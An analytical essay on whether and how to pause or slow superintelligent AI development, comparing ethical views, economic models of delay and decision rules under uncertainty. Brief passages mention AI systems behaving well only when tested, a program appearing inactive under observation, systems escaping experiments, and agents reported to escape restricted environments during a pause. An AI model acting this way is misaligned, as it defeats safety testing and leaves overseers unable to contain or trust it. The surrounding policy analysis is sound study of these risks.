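This shows that existing people should be willing to give up a lot to make AI safer, which could include time. It isn't an argument for delay by itself, because money spent on safety need not slow AI down. If every death counts equally and AI would prevent all the deaths that now occur, a year's delay must cut launch risk by more than about 0.8 percentage points, the share of people who die each year, to save more existing people than it loses.

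Klement reports in *Preventing the Terminator scenario*, an investment newsletter, that the justified spending in Jones's work rises considerably, to 29.5% of output a year, if people value the lives of their children and grandchildren. On the person-affecting view, children who are already alive count in their own right, but grandchildren who don't exist yet can count only because people alive today care about them.

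Suppose we add to Bostrom's model a person who values humanity's survival after her death as much as 1,400 extra years of her own life. If humanity would otherwise survive, the break-even risk for launching now rather than never falls from 97% to 49%. If launch risk is 20% and falls by 10% a year, her best wait is about seven years, ten times as long as in the original model. The 1,400 figure is invented, and the calculation counts only what one living person wants, with no separate weight for future people.

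Discounting also brings the two views closer. It reduces the value of distant generations on the impersonal view and the value of very long lives on the person-affecting view. Two people who hold different views may therefore disagree much less about AI if both discount heavily than if neither does.

### The worst state and the worst-off person

Maximin, as used so far, compares the worst state of the world under each policy. Prioritarianism instead gives priority to the people who are worst off. It holds that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone whose life is going badly.

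Bostrom argues that giving priority to people who are worse off usually favours an earlier launch, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose from a failed launch and more to gain from a successful one. Many of them also can't wait for a safer launch. He notes that people in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, even though poor countries have younger populations.

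His basic formula shows how far personal interests can diverge. If launch risk falls by 10% a year, launching now is best for someone with eight years left on average at any risk below about 54%. Someone with 60 years left should wait until the risk has fallen to about 13%, which takes about four years from 20% and nearly 13 years from 50%.

Whether the old should have priority depends on how we decide who is badly off. Bostrom considers four ways of taking length of life into account.

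| Who counts as worse off | Who gains priority | Effect on the best launch date |
|---|---|---|
| People with fewer years left | The old and the sick | Earlier |
| People who have lived fewer years so far | The young | Pulls towards later |
| People whose whole lives will be shorter | In rich countries, older people on balance | Earlier in rich countries, unclear in poor ones |
| People who may not reach about seventy | The young | Much later |

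Bostrom rejects the second way with an example. A 10-year-old and a 20-year-old have the same disease, which will kill each of them at 30. A single dose of medicine would let one of them live to 50. Bostrom finds it implausible that the 10-year-old has a stronger claim just for having lived fewer years.

Bostrom calls the last way the "full cup" view, because it treats a life of about seventy years as complete and further years as adding little. On this view, superintelligence has less to offer the old, while the young could still lose most of their lives in a failed launch. He thinks people find the view plausible because old age now often brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

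The study is good evidence that old people value their lives, even in poor health. It does not settle whether society should give someone who has had 80 years priority over someone who has had 20. One could agree that extra years are just as valuable to the older person and still think fairness gives the younger one a stronger claim.

Giving priority to the worst off can also favour caution if we judge who is worst off by how their whole lives turn out instead of by their present prospects. A five-year-old killed by a failed launch gets five years of life, while an 80-year-old who dies waiting for a cure gets 80. Some young children will also die of disease during a delay, but a failed launch would kill all young children. Bostrom gives priority according to how people would fare without superintelligence, so he doesn't count children as badly off just because a launch might kill them.

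### Choosing without settling whose welfare counts

Someone who finds both views plausible could give each a probability and maximize expected value across them. If she measures value in years of life, the impersonal view will usually determine her choice. Eight billion people living 1,400 years each adds up to about 10^13 years, while Pettigrew's long happy future contains 10^19. If a successful launch led to such a future, a 1% credence in the impersonal view would outweigh a 99% credence in the other. This result assumes that a year of life is worth the same on both views, which neither view requires. The method also gives the most influence to whichever view involves the largest numbers, however implausible that view is.

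Another approach is to look for a compromise that is not a large loss under either view. The next table uses the two timing models, with a launch risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year and a background hazard of 0.1%.

| Wait before launch | Average years left for people alive today | Humanity's chance of a secure future |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months, the best wait for people alive today | 1,121 | 81% |
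| 8 years | 1,055 | 91% |
| 29 years, the best wait for humanity's survival | 692 | 96% |

An eight-year wait falls about 6% short of the best possible result on each view, which makes it the minimax-regret choice if we measure each loss as a share of that best result. Waiting 29 years would reduce the life expectancy of people alive today by 38%, mostly to gain the last five percentage points of safety. The compromise would change if the launch risk or the rate of safety progress were different, or if we gave one view more weight than the other.

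Faster safety research improves the results on both views, and medicine that keeps people alive during the wait reduces the conflict between them. The compromise requires the launch to go ahead after eight years. If the launch never happened, people alive today would have about 40 years left on average, and humanity would remain exposed to the background hazard.

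## Whether delay can be undone

Supporters of a temporary delay usually assume that somebody can end it on time. Their standard reply to the case for speed is that waiting keeps both choices open, because a government can lift a pause but nobody can reverse extinction. Economists call the value of keeping a choice open "option value".

Keeping an option open is valuable only if we may learn something in the meantime that would change what we do. Irreversibility alone does not make waiting worthwhile. If it did, the same argument would have applied to the industrial revolution, which was also irreversible.

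### What the information is worth

Suppose a government can launch an AI system now or one period later. The system has a 20% chance of being unsafe, in which case launching it would kill everyone. Tests during the wait will reveal whether it is safe. In the invented figures below, a later success is worth less than an immediate one, and life without superintelligence is worth 50.

| Plan | If the system is safe | If it is unsafe | Expected value |
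|---|---|---|---|
| Launch now | 100 | 0 | 80 |
| Never launch | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Wait, then launch whatever the tests show | 90 | 0 | 72 |
| Wait, then launch only if the tests show it is safe | 90 | 50 | 82 |

The information from the tests is worth 10 points, the difference between the last two rows, and waiting for it loses 8. A government that acts on the results therefore gains 2 points overall by waiting, while one that ignores them would do better to launch at once. Waiting for the tests is the best plan if the launch risk is above about 17%.

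At a 20% launch risk, waiting is better than launching now only if the tests catch more than 80% of unsafe systems. Even with perfect tests, waiting is worse if the pause has more than about a 6% chance of becoming permanent. At a 50% launch risk, the tests need to catch only 20% of unsafe systems. With perfect tests, waiting is then better unless the pause is certain to become permanent.

Maximin assigns no value to keeping an option open. A permanent ban and a pause until perfect tests exist both have a worst outcome of 50, so maximin ranks them equally. If the tests can miss an unsafe system, it ranks the ban higher.

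### Acemoglu and Lensman's case for gradual adoption

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), the economists Acemoglu and Lensman model an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have harmful uses, an event they call a disaster. Some sectors using it then cannot switch back, and they suffer damage that grows with the technology's power. For example, schools might be unable to get rid of language models even after learning that the models harm students.

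People learn by watching. If the initial probability that a disaster will ever happen is *μ*, and it would arrive at a rate *λ*, then after *t* quiet years the probability has fallen to

*μ* e^(−*λt*) / (*μ* e^(−*λt*) + 1 − *μ*).

A sector should switch when the extra output it would gain now exceeds its expected loss from a disaster. That expected loss is the current chance of disaster, times the chance that the sector gets stuck, times what it would lose if stuck. The sectors that would lose least should switch first.

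The next table applies Acemoglu and Lensman's formula to their example. The initial probability of disaster is 20%, and a disaster would take an average of 20 years to arrive. Half of the sectors using the new technology would then be unable to switch back to the old one, with damage of one to five times their output. The old technology grows at 2% a year.

| Quiet years so far | Remaining probability of disaster | Sectors that should have switched if the new technology grows 2.6% a year | If it grows 3.8% a year |
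|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13% | none | under 1% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | all | 58% |
| 60 | 1% | all | all |

Adoption starts slowly and then accelerates. More surprisingly, a faster-growing technology should eventually spread more slowly, because its potential damage also grows faster and a short delay matters less when most of the benefits lie far in the future. This result holds only if the damage would exceed the technology's output. In sectors where the damage would be smaller than the output, faster growth is a reason to switch sooner.

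Private companies would adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore suggest taxing its use, or barring it from the most hazardous sectors until the risk is low.

Acemoglu and Lensman's model supports restricting the use of AI better than it supports pausing its development. Delay is reversible in the model because they assume that the technology keeps improving whether or not anyone uses it, so a society that waits 20 years gets a technology with 20 years of improvements. They warn that their conclusions depend on such assumptions and that the main quantities are very uncertain.

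### Gans's case for learning through use

People in that model also learn at the same speed whether every sector uses the technology or none does. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, the economist Gans (2024) calls this "lab learning" and asks what happens if people discover harms only by using AI. In his two-period model, the chance of discovering a harm in the first period equals the share of possible uses that society has adopted.

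Suppose full use of AI brings a benefit of 1 per period, but also causes damage of 4 if AI is harmful. If nobody can learn anything, adopting AI is worthwhile only when the chance that it is harmful is below 25%. The table gives the best level of use in the first period, without discounting.

| Chance that AI is harmful | No learning | Learning through use, if society can reverse adoption | Learning through use, if it cannot |
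|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | full | full | 67% |
| 27% | none | full | 45% |
| 35% | none | full | none |
| 45% | none | none | none |

A pessimist who would otherwise reject AI should adopt it fully if adoption is reversible (second row). She expects to lose 0.08 in the first period, but she will then know whether to continue, and that knowledge is worth 0.73 in the second. If adoption is irreversible, she should still try AI on a limited scale. An optimist should become more cautious (first row), because a smaller trial leaves less to regret.

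How we can realistically learn about a harm depends on the harm. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of Gans's work, lists misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as harms that are hard to assess without real-world use. Laboratory tests can show what a system does, but not how millions of people will respond to it.

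Extinction is different, because nobody would be left to use the lesson. Gans is mainly concerned with harms like those of earlier information technology, and he notes that fears of catastrophe concern more general AI than today's. His argument supports releasing weaker systems whose failures people can survive, but not launching a superintelligence to find out whether it is safe. Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI* proposes small-scale experiments instead of a pause, while the damage can still be limited. With the most dangerous systems, it may be impossible to limit the damage even in a small experiment if the system can escape.

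### When a temporary moratorium becomes permanent

Bostrom lists fourteen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire, but he gives no probabilities. The most direct threat to resuming AI development later is that a short moratorium could become a permanent ban or governments could keep extending it.

Germany's nuclear power policy is a possible precedent for a temporary pause becoming permanent. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, the government announced a three-month moratorium, which soon became part of a plan to close every German nuclear plant. However, Germany had passed a law to phase out nuclear power years before the accident, so the moratorium mostly revived an old policy.

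Other pauses have ended. In 2014 the United States government stopped funding certain experiments that could make dangerous viruses spread more easily, and it lifted the pause three years later after adopting new review rules. OpenAI resumed training in 2026 after an 11-day pause. We cannot estimate from these few cases how often a pause becomes permanent, but the pauses that ended had sponsors who wanted the work to continue.

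Bostrom describes two ways in which an AI pause could drag on even if everyone intended to end it. In the first, the people in charge keep postponing the launch, like a swimmer putting off getting into cold water, because each time the date arrives, the danger is immediate and the benefits are still distant. The second can happen even if no one changes their mind. If the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, each group may prefer to wait for decades, and by then a new group with the same preference will have replaced them. Competition would probably prevent this, but a single dominant developer or an international body could postpone a launch indefinitely.

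Many supporters of delay do not want a permanent ban. *Bostrom Goes Unheard* quotes Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who says its leaders would consider it the worst catastrophe in history if humanity never built artificial general intelligence. He accepts that humanity might wait too long but thinks the danger of not waiting long enough is far greater. This answers the charge that supporters of delay secretly want AI never to arrive. It gives less assurance that a moratorium would be lifted, because the people who win one may not be those who decide when it ends.

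### Computing power that accumulates during a pause

A pause might also lead to a sudden leap in AI ability when it ends, if companies stop training larger models while chips and algorithms keep improving. People would then have no time to adapt to systems of intermediate ability, and researchers would have no chance to study them. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* calls the unused capacity that builds up during the pause a hardware overhang.

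A commenter on the online essay *Against argument from overhang risk* estimates that a given sum could buy 64 times as much computing power after a three-year pause. This assumes three new generations of chips, each four times better than the last. If a new generation came only every two years, the same sum would buy 8 times as much. Either increase would be large, but companies would still need time to build data centres and train the models.

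AI Impacts looked for examples of overhang in other technologies and found none. This is weak evidence against the danger, because few technologies have depended on an input that kept improving while a ban prevented its use. Its *Cruxes for overhang* questions whether good historical analogues exist.

*Against argument from overhang risk* points out that a sudden rebound that makes up some of the lost time would make a pause harmful overall only if it also left safety research further behind, at the same level of AI capability, than it would have been without the pause. Suppose a dangerous system needs 64 times today's computing power, and companies would otherwise reach that level in three years. They could reach it soon after a three-year pause, but no earlier than they would have without one. Researchers would lose three years of studying intermediate models, which may or may not outweigh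 what they learned during the pause.

A government can reduce this danger by lifting the limit gradually. A 64-fold leap is six doublings, so allowing one every three months would spread it over 18 months. As AI Impacts notes, overhang matters only if companies evade the policy or governments reverse it suddenly. But a limit on computing power does not stop algorithms from improving. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore also want to ban research into better algorithms, though that ban would be much harder to enforce.

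### Secret programmes and lasting surveillance

Work that a pause forbids may continue in secret or in military programmes. If a national moratorium exempts national security, Bostrom fears that AI research will move from companies to the armed forces. That could reduce public oversight, increase interest in destructive uses, make safety research less competent and raise the risk of a coup. Lifting the moratorium would not automatically return the work, or the power it brought, to civilians.

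A country could secretly break an agreement to pause AI, as the Soviet Union did with the 1972 convention against biological weapons. The convention had no inspection system, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme for years after joining. Large AI projects may be easier to find than biological laboratories because they need large data centres. Bostrom suggests that inspectors could verify that the biggest centres in the United States and China were idle during an agreed pause. A commenter on *AI pause will likely backfire*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, thinks that nobody could monitor an immediate pause, let alone enforce it. The commenter would support one only if it were used to set up institutions that reduce the danger after it ends.

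Closing these loopholes requires enforcement, which may outlast the pause. In 2001 the United States Congress gave investigators new surveillance powers, many of which were due to expire at the end of 2005. It made most of those permanent in 2006. A worldwide ban on AI could create a far more powerful inspection agency with its own reasons to keep operating.

The longer such a system lasts, the more intrusive it must be. Suppose a dangerous AI system needs 100,000 chips today, and better algorithms cut that number by two-thirds each year. After five years, inspectors would have to monitor anyone with about 400 chips, and after ten years anyone with two. Inspectors might need access to a few dozen data centres for a short pause, but a long one could require access to offices and homes. Bostrom mentions an extreme case in which ordinary computers become powerful enough to run dangerous AI systems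 and no government can control them.

Even a pause that ends on schedule cannot be undone for people who die during it but would have been saved by earlier AI. Extinction, however, would kill everyone else too.

### Pausing too early and losing the next chance

Bostrom worries that if governments pause too early, people will conclude that the pause was pointless and refuse another when it would help. Ignored warnings may also make people refuse a later pause if no catastrophe follows. Badly written rules could keep companies busy with paperwork that doesn't reduce the real danger. A campaign for a pause could polarise opinion, provoke violence or unite AI companies against safety researchers. But he thinks a failed campaign might increase funding for safety research.

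These concerns add to Bostrom's main reason for pausing late, which is that researchers can learn most from a finished system. His model with safety tests shows how a government or company could use what researchers learn. The system starts with an unknown risk of causing extinction, equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%. Safety work gradually lowers that risk. Each time the risk has fallen by another 20% of its level, researchers run a new test, which the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk.

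The average of the seven risks is 50%. If we ignore the safety work between tests, one pass lowers the average to about 20% and a second lowers it to 12%, while a failure on the first test raises it to 80%. The best plan therefore makes the launch date depend on the test results. The developer launches early if the system keeps passing, and keeps working on it if it keeps failing.

The tests in this model separate terrible systems from tolerable ones but are poor at finer distinctions. A system with a 20% chance of killing everyone passes four times out of five. Real tests could be worse, because a system might recognise a test and behave well until it is launched, in which case a pass would provide much less reassurance than Bostrom assumes. Tokson gives an early, simple example of a program that learned to look inactive under observation.

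### Which delays keep the option to resume

Bostrom's comparison of different pauses suggests that the easiest ones to end are also the hardest to sustain.

| Kind of delay | What ends it | Main threat to the option to resume |
|---|---|---|
| The leader uses up its lead | A rival catches up, or the leader decides to resume | The leader may not regain its lead |
| A national moratorium | The government lifts it | Public hostility to AI, or work moving to the military |
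| A short suspension agreed by leading countries | An agreed date | Secret work during the suspension |
| A worldwide ban | The members agree to lift it | Nobody outside the ban can restart development |

A leader that slows alone keeps the most freedom to resume, but its lead may last only a few months. A worldwide ban can last long enough for much more research but is the most likely to become permanent. A short agreed suspension falls between the two. Bostrom thinks a moratorium is less likely to last too long if officials adopt it for practical reasons than if a political movement wins it by stigmatising superintelligence.

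An early pause tends to lose more of the option to decide later than a late one does. The early pause has to last longer before researchers can test the system that matters, so more computing power accumulates and enforcement has to reach further. A late pause loses its advantage if the finished system can escape or if its owners can't resist launching it.

A fixed end date prevents endless postponement but does not ensure that the system will be safe by then. In the two-period example, waiting and then launching regardless was worth only 72, less than launching now. A pause that ends only after good test results was worth 82, but officials can keep demanding better results. A rule could set an end date and allow extensions only if the system fails specified tests. In the example, the case for making the pause expire by default is strongest when the launch risk is 20%, because even a small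 chance of a permanent ban cancels the benefit of waiting. At 50%, continuing the pause by default is safer.

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, reach a similar conclusion from worst-case reasoning. Their regulator wants the rule with the best guaranteed result because it doesn't know what a developer is learning. The developer is more willing than the regulator to continue, so a few years without a disaster may make it just optimistic enough to go on when the regulator would stop. A tax that rises with the amount of research can then fail badly. The best rule lets the developer work freely up to a limit and then stops it completely. If the regulator also learns, it should adjust the limit in response to its own evidence, not the developer's assurances. The stop can therefore be temporary, provided that the regulator has enough expertise to recognise good evidence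 and is willing to raise the limit when it finds such evidence.

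## Decision rules and policies that do not rest on one worst case

A limit that officials can adjust guards against both too much development and too much delay. Under maximin, this advantage does not count once every option can end in extinction. In the four-state table, for example, all three options tie. Other rules break the tie by using the best outcomes, the forecasts or both.

### Hurwicz's mixture of best and worst

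The economist Leonid Hurwicz, who later shared a Nobel prize, set out one such rule in notes for the Cowles Commission in 1951, according to *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020). The decision-maker picks a weight *α* between 0 and 1 to express her optimism, and scores each option as

*α* × best outcome + (1 − *α*) × worst outcome.

At *α* = 0 this is maximin, and at *α* = 1 it is maximax.

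| Option | Score with all four states | Score without D |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | 100*α* | 100*α* |
| Unilateral slowdown | 70*α* | 70*α* |
| Coordinated slowdown | 70*α* | 60 + 10*α* |

With all four states, continuing ranks first at any *α* above zero. The worst outcomes are all 0, so only the best outcomes affect the ranking, and a pessimist who gives the best outcome a weight of 1% chooses the same option as an extreme optimist. Without D, the disaster that only advanced AI would have averted, the coordinated slowdown ranks first unless *α* is above two-thirds. But if continuing could lead to an outcome worth 1,000, an *α* of just over 6% would be enough to rank continuing first.

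Choosing the policy with the best possible outcome is reasonable for someone who knows nothing about the probabilities. If every policy could end equally badly, a better best outcome is at least some reason to choose one. But equally bad outcomes need not be equally likely, and most people in the AI debate think they know something about how likely they are. The Hurwicz rule also ranks the two slowdowns equally, although the coordinated one is better in state C and no worse elsewhere. Gaspars-Wieloch objects that the rule can give illogical results, and proposes scoring options on a wider range of their good and bad outcomes.

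*A Generalised Hurwicz Criterion* (2020) describes a version that ranks an option's outcomes from worst to best and gives every position a weight. Continuing yields 0, 80, 90 and 100, and the coordinated slowdown yields 0, 60, 60 and 70. Continuing is at least as good in every position, so it ranks higher unless all the weight is on the worst outcome. But if we split state B in two, the second-worst outcome of continuing falls to 0, and someone who gives that position enough weight will prefer the coordinated slowdown. The extra weights therefore bring back leximin's sensitivity to how finely we describe the states.

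Forecasts make the choice less one-sided. Suppose C has a probability of 9% and D a probability of 1% in every admissible forecast. The probability of B, in which the present pace ends in extinction, ranges from 10% to 60% across the forecasts, and state A has the remaining probability.

| Option | Expected utility if B is 10% likely | If B is 60% likely |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | 88.1 | 38.1 |
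| Unilateral slowdown | 62.0 | 57.0 |
| Coordinated slowdown | 67.4 | 62.4 |

The first figure, for example, is 0.8 × 100 + 0.1 × 0 + 0.09 × 80 + 0.01 × 90. With Hurwicz's weights applied to each option's highest and lowest expected utility, continuing scores best only if *α* is above 54%. Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) object in *Tough enough?* that this version still gives the most extreme forecasts too much influence, because a policy's results under moderate forecasts don't affect its score.

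### Bewley's rule and the choice of status quo

*Knightian decision theory. Part I* (Bewley, 2002) drops the assumption that a rational person can always rank two options. One option is better than another only if it has higher expected utility under every admissible probability distribution. If the ranking differs between distributions, the decision-maker keeps the status quo.

A coordinated slowdown is better than a unilateral one under every forecast in the example. Compared with continuing, it is 20.7 points worse if B is 10% likely and 24.3 points better if B is 60% likely. Which option we choose therefore depends on which one we call the status quo.

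One candidate is continuing at today's pace. Another is staying at today's technology, with nobody building anything more capable. Suppose an agreed halt at today's technology is worth 50 in states A, B and C, and 0 in D. Its expected utility is then 49.5 on every forecast, because each gives D a 1% probability.

| Status quo | What is better than it on every forecast | What Bewley's rule favours |
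|---|---|---|
| Today's pace | Nothing | Continuing |
| Today's technology | Both slowdowns, but not continuing | A coordinated slowdown |

Two people with the same values and forecasts can therefore get opposite advice if they define the status quo differently. If it is today's technology, developers must show that going further at full speed is better on every forecast, whereas if it is today's pace of development, supporters of a slowdown must show that slowing down is better on every forecast.

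Bewley defines the starting point as planned behaviour. This favours today's pace, since AI companies already plan to build more capable systems. But the public, who would share the risk, never adopted that plan. A system with abilities that nobody anticipated could also count as a new option, even for the company that built it. Bewley adds that a rational person may keep the status quo but does not have to, so his rule cannot show that either side is irrational.

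Sunstein reports that American guidance for regulators, in force until 2023, suggested that they consider deferring a decision when they lacked data, but warned that delay has costs. Waiting for more evidence does not settle whether to slow AI development, because the effect depends on who waits. Development continues when a regulator defers a rule, but a company that defers a launch delays development of that system.

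The same inertia could later keep a slowdown in place. In Bewley's main version of the theory, an option becomes the new starting point once someone has chosen it. A slowdown with no end date would then end only if ending it were better under every admissible forecast. If the slowdown has an end date, resuming on that date is the starting point, so an extension would have to be better under every admissible forecast.

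Mogensen and Thorstad object to unanimity rules because a single forecast can block a change. In the example, the coordinated slowdown has the higher expected utility if B is more than 33% likely. If one forecast were 32% and all the others were above 50%, a unanimity rule would still keep the present pace. Bewley accepts that people may consider a theory defective if it often gives no answer, but he suspects that this indeterminacy is a real feature of how people decide.

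### Weighing the forecasts

Smooth ambiguity aversion, which Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji proposed in 2005, avoids vetoes by giving each forecast a weight. The decision-maker calculates an option's expected utility on each forecast, then averages the results so that low ones count for more. Suppose she gives a weight of 40% to the forecast that B is 60% likely, and 60% to the forecast that it is 10% likely. The plain average is 68.1 for continuing and 65.4 for the coordinated slowdown. If she averages the logarithms of the expected utilities instead, a fairly mild form of caution, continuing is worth about 63 and the slowdown still about 65, so she slows down. The main objection, which goes back to Savage, is that weights on forecasts combine into a single probability for each state. Her weights imply that B is 30% likely, and at 30% continuing has the higher expected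 utility. A defender could answer with Ellsberg's urn, where many people treat a known chance of one-third differently from an unknown chance that averages one-third. Mogensen and Thorstad also find it implausible to require exact weights from someone whose evidence is too poor for exact probabilities.

*What Makes A Good Decision?* (Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso, 2011) defines robust satisficing as choosing the option that is good enough in the widest range of circumstances. Mogensen and Thorstad examine the form associated with Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND, who use computer simulations to test policies against many possible futures. The table below gives the share of forecasts on which each option is good enough, if we spread the forecasts evenly from 10% to 60%.

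| Expected utility that counts as good enough | Continue | Unilateral slowdown | Coordinated slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 76% | 100% | 100% |
| 60 | 56% | 40% | 100% |
| 65 | 46% | 0% | 48% |
| 70 | 36% | 0% | 0% |

Someone who mainly wants to avoid disaster will set a low threshold and can choose a coordinated slowdown, while someone who would regard 67 points as a failure will continue.

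Mogensen and Thorstad compare the choice to an election in which each forecast counts as a vote for every option that does well enough on it. They prefer this to counting each forecast only for its best option, because similar options would then split the vote. In the example, the coordinated slowdown is best on 54% of forecasts and continuing is best on 46%. If the slowdown were offered as two nearly identical treaties, each might be best on only 27%, and continuing would win. For a similar reason, they want a fixed threshold for "well enough" rather than one based on regret, which changes when someone proposes another option.

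The main objection is that counting forecasts treats them as equally probable. Mogensen and Thorstad reply that the evidence may be too vague for any one forecast to be the correct one, in which case the count is not a probability. They are unsure how persuasive this reply is, and they admit that it fails if we count states, since exactly one state is the true one. With a threshold of 60, the two options tie, because continuing is good enough in A, C and D, and the coordinated slowdown is good enough in A, B and C. Splitting B in two would break the tie in favor of the slowdown, while splitting D would favor continuing.

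### A limit that moves with the regulator's evidence

All these rules take the outcomes in the table as given, but a well-designed policy can improve those outcomes. In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, a regulator and a developer start with the same probability that a technology is beneficial rather than harmful. The developer advances the technology step by step and cannot undo a step. For example, people who have learned to build a bomb still know how. The developer learns privately along the way, and the regulator does not know what it will learn, how fast, or whether it will learn anything. The developer may also be more eager than the regulator to continue, because other people bear some of the harm.

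Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the rule with the best guaranteed result combines a hard limit with a fixed tax. To take part, the developer pays a fee equal to what it would expect to gain by going up to the limit without learning anything. It then pays nothing for each further step.

The fee is safe to charge because the developer can ignore new information, so getting it can only make taking part more attractive. With no charge per step, the developer stops early only if its own evidence is bad, and the more cautious regulator would then want to stop too. The hard limit stops a developer whose evidence is good enough for itself but not for the regulator. The regulator's worst case under this rule is that the developer learns nothing. That could happen under any other rule too, so no other rule can guarantee a better result.

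In an invented example, each step is worth 1 to both parties if the technology is beneficial, which is 80% likely. If it is harmful, the developer loses 1 per step, while the regulator loses *n* + *n*²/2 over *n* steps. The developer expects to gain 0.6 per step, so without a limit it would go on as far as it could. After 20 steps, the regulator's expected result would be −28. The two parties' combined expected payoff, 1.2*n* − 0.1*n*², is highest at six steps, so the best limit is six steps, with a fee of 3.6.

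Without the fee, the regulator would stop after three steps. The fee compensates it for allowing three more, but money is poor compensation for a risk of extinction. Koh and Sanguanmoo allow for a regulator that values revenue less, which moves the limit closer to three steps.

The table shows the new limit after a single test result changes the regulator's estimate, provided the developer has not already passed that limit.

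| Regulator's probability that the technology is beneficial | Limit if revenue counts fully | Limit if revenue counts one-tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2.7 steps | 1.5 steps |
| 80% | 6 steps | 3.3 steps |
| 90% | 16 steps | 8.8 steps |

The developer's optimism does not change the limit, because the regulator cannot tell whether that optimism is based on strong or weak evidence. The regulator may allow some extra steps if it expects to learn a lot from a little more development. Koh and Sanguanmoo do not want to delay technology forever, which they call "a different kind of tragedy".

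This rule makes the worst outcome of continuing less bad while keeping some of the benefits that further development might bring. However, the regulator still needs a probability that the technology is beneficial, and people dispute that probability for AI. It could use the lowest admissible probability, but in the example, any figure of 50% or less would rule out development. The model also has only one developer, so it does not cover a foreign rival that ignores the limit.

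Koh and Sanguanmoo compare their rule to regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test new products under supervision. By 2020, more than 50 jurisdictions had used some form of sandbox for financial technology, and the European Union's AI Act requires member states to set them up for AI. These precedents show that regulators can supervise trials, but not that they can make a powerful AI company stop at a limit.

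### Verification, medical AI and a prepared pause

Verification lets rivals check whether each has really slowed down. In the four-state table, it can turn a unilateral slowdown into a coordinated one and raise the outcome in state C from 0 to 60. With C at 9%, this adds 5.4 points to the expected outcome on every forecast, or 2.7 if verification stops the rival only half the time. Under maximin, verification that might fail has no value. Building verification need not slow anyone down, so people who want to continue would lose little by supporting it. However, in the models of AI races, slightly better monitoring can encourage each side to wait for the other.

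Verification does nothing about state D, but governments could address it by supporting AI that designs vaccines, detects outbreaks or repairs software, while limiting more general systems. They could also prepare to pause briefly once a very capable system exists, when researchers can learn most from studying it. The next table uses invented figures for both proposals and assumes that they work.

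| State | Continue | Continue, then pause briefly | Coordinated slowdown | Coordinated slowdown with medical and defensive AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. AI is safe at the present pace | 100 | 95 | 70 | 80 |
| B. The present pace ends in extinction | 0 | 50 | 60 | 60 |
| C. A careless rival overtakes whoever slows alone | 80 | 75 | 60 | 60 |
| D. Another disaster strikes during the delay | 90 | 85 | 0 | 50 |
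| Worst outcome | 0 | 50 | 0 | 50 |

Medical and defensive AI would raise the worst outcome of a coordinated slowdown from 0 to 50. Under the Hurwicz rule, continuing without a pause would then be better only if *α* were above 71%, rather than for any *α* above zero. People who think AI is safe would gain too, because some of its benefits would arrive sooner.

Specialised AI might not be powerful enough to stop every disaster in D. If it stopped only half of them, the coordinated slowdown would again tie with continuing under maximin, but its expected utility would fall by only a quarter of a point. Because AI for biology can also help attackers, the proposal is safer when applied to outbreak detection and vaccine production than to tools that can create new viruses, unless governments control who can use those tools.

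On every forecast in the example, a late pause that always works has a higher expected utility than continuing or a coordinated slowdown. Bewley's rule would therefore favour it over both, whether the status quo was today's pace or today's technology. A less reliable pause would have to prevent the catastrophe in B more than 90% of the time to beat both on every forecast. If it worked only 50% of the time, continuing would beat it if B is 10% likely, and a coordinated slowdown would beat it if B is 60% likely.

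A government could improve these odds by deciding, before the system exists, which test results would trigger a pause, who could order it, where researchers would isolate the system and what would end the pause. It could also agree on inspections with rivals, since a pause that outlasts the leader's lead depends on them holding back too. But agents escaped from their restricted environments even during OpenAI's 11-day pause, so a success rate above 90% would be hard to achieve with a more capable system.
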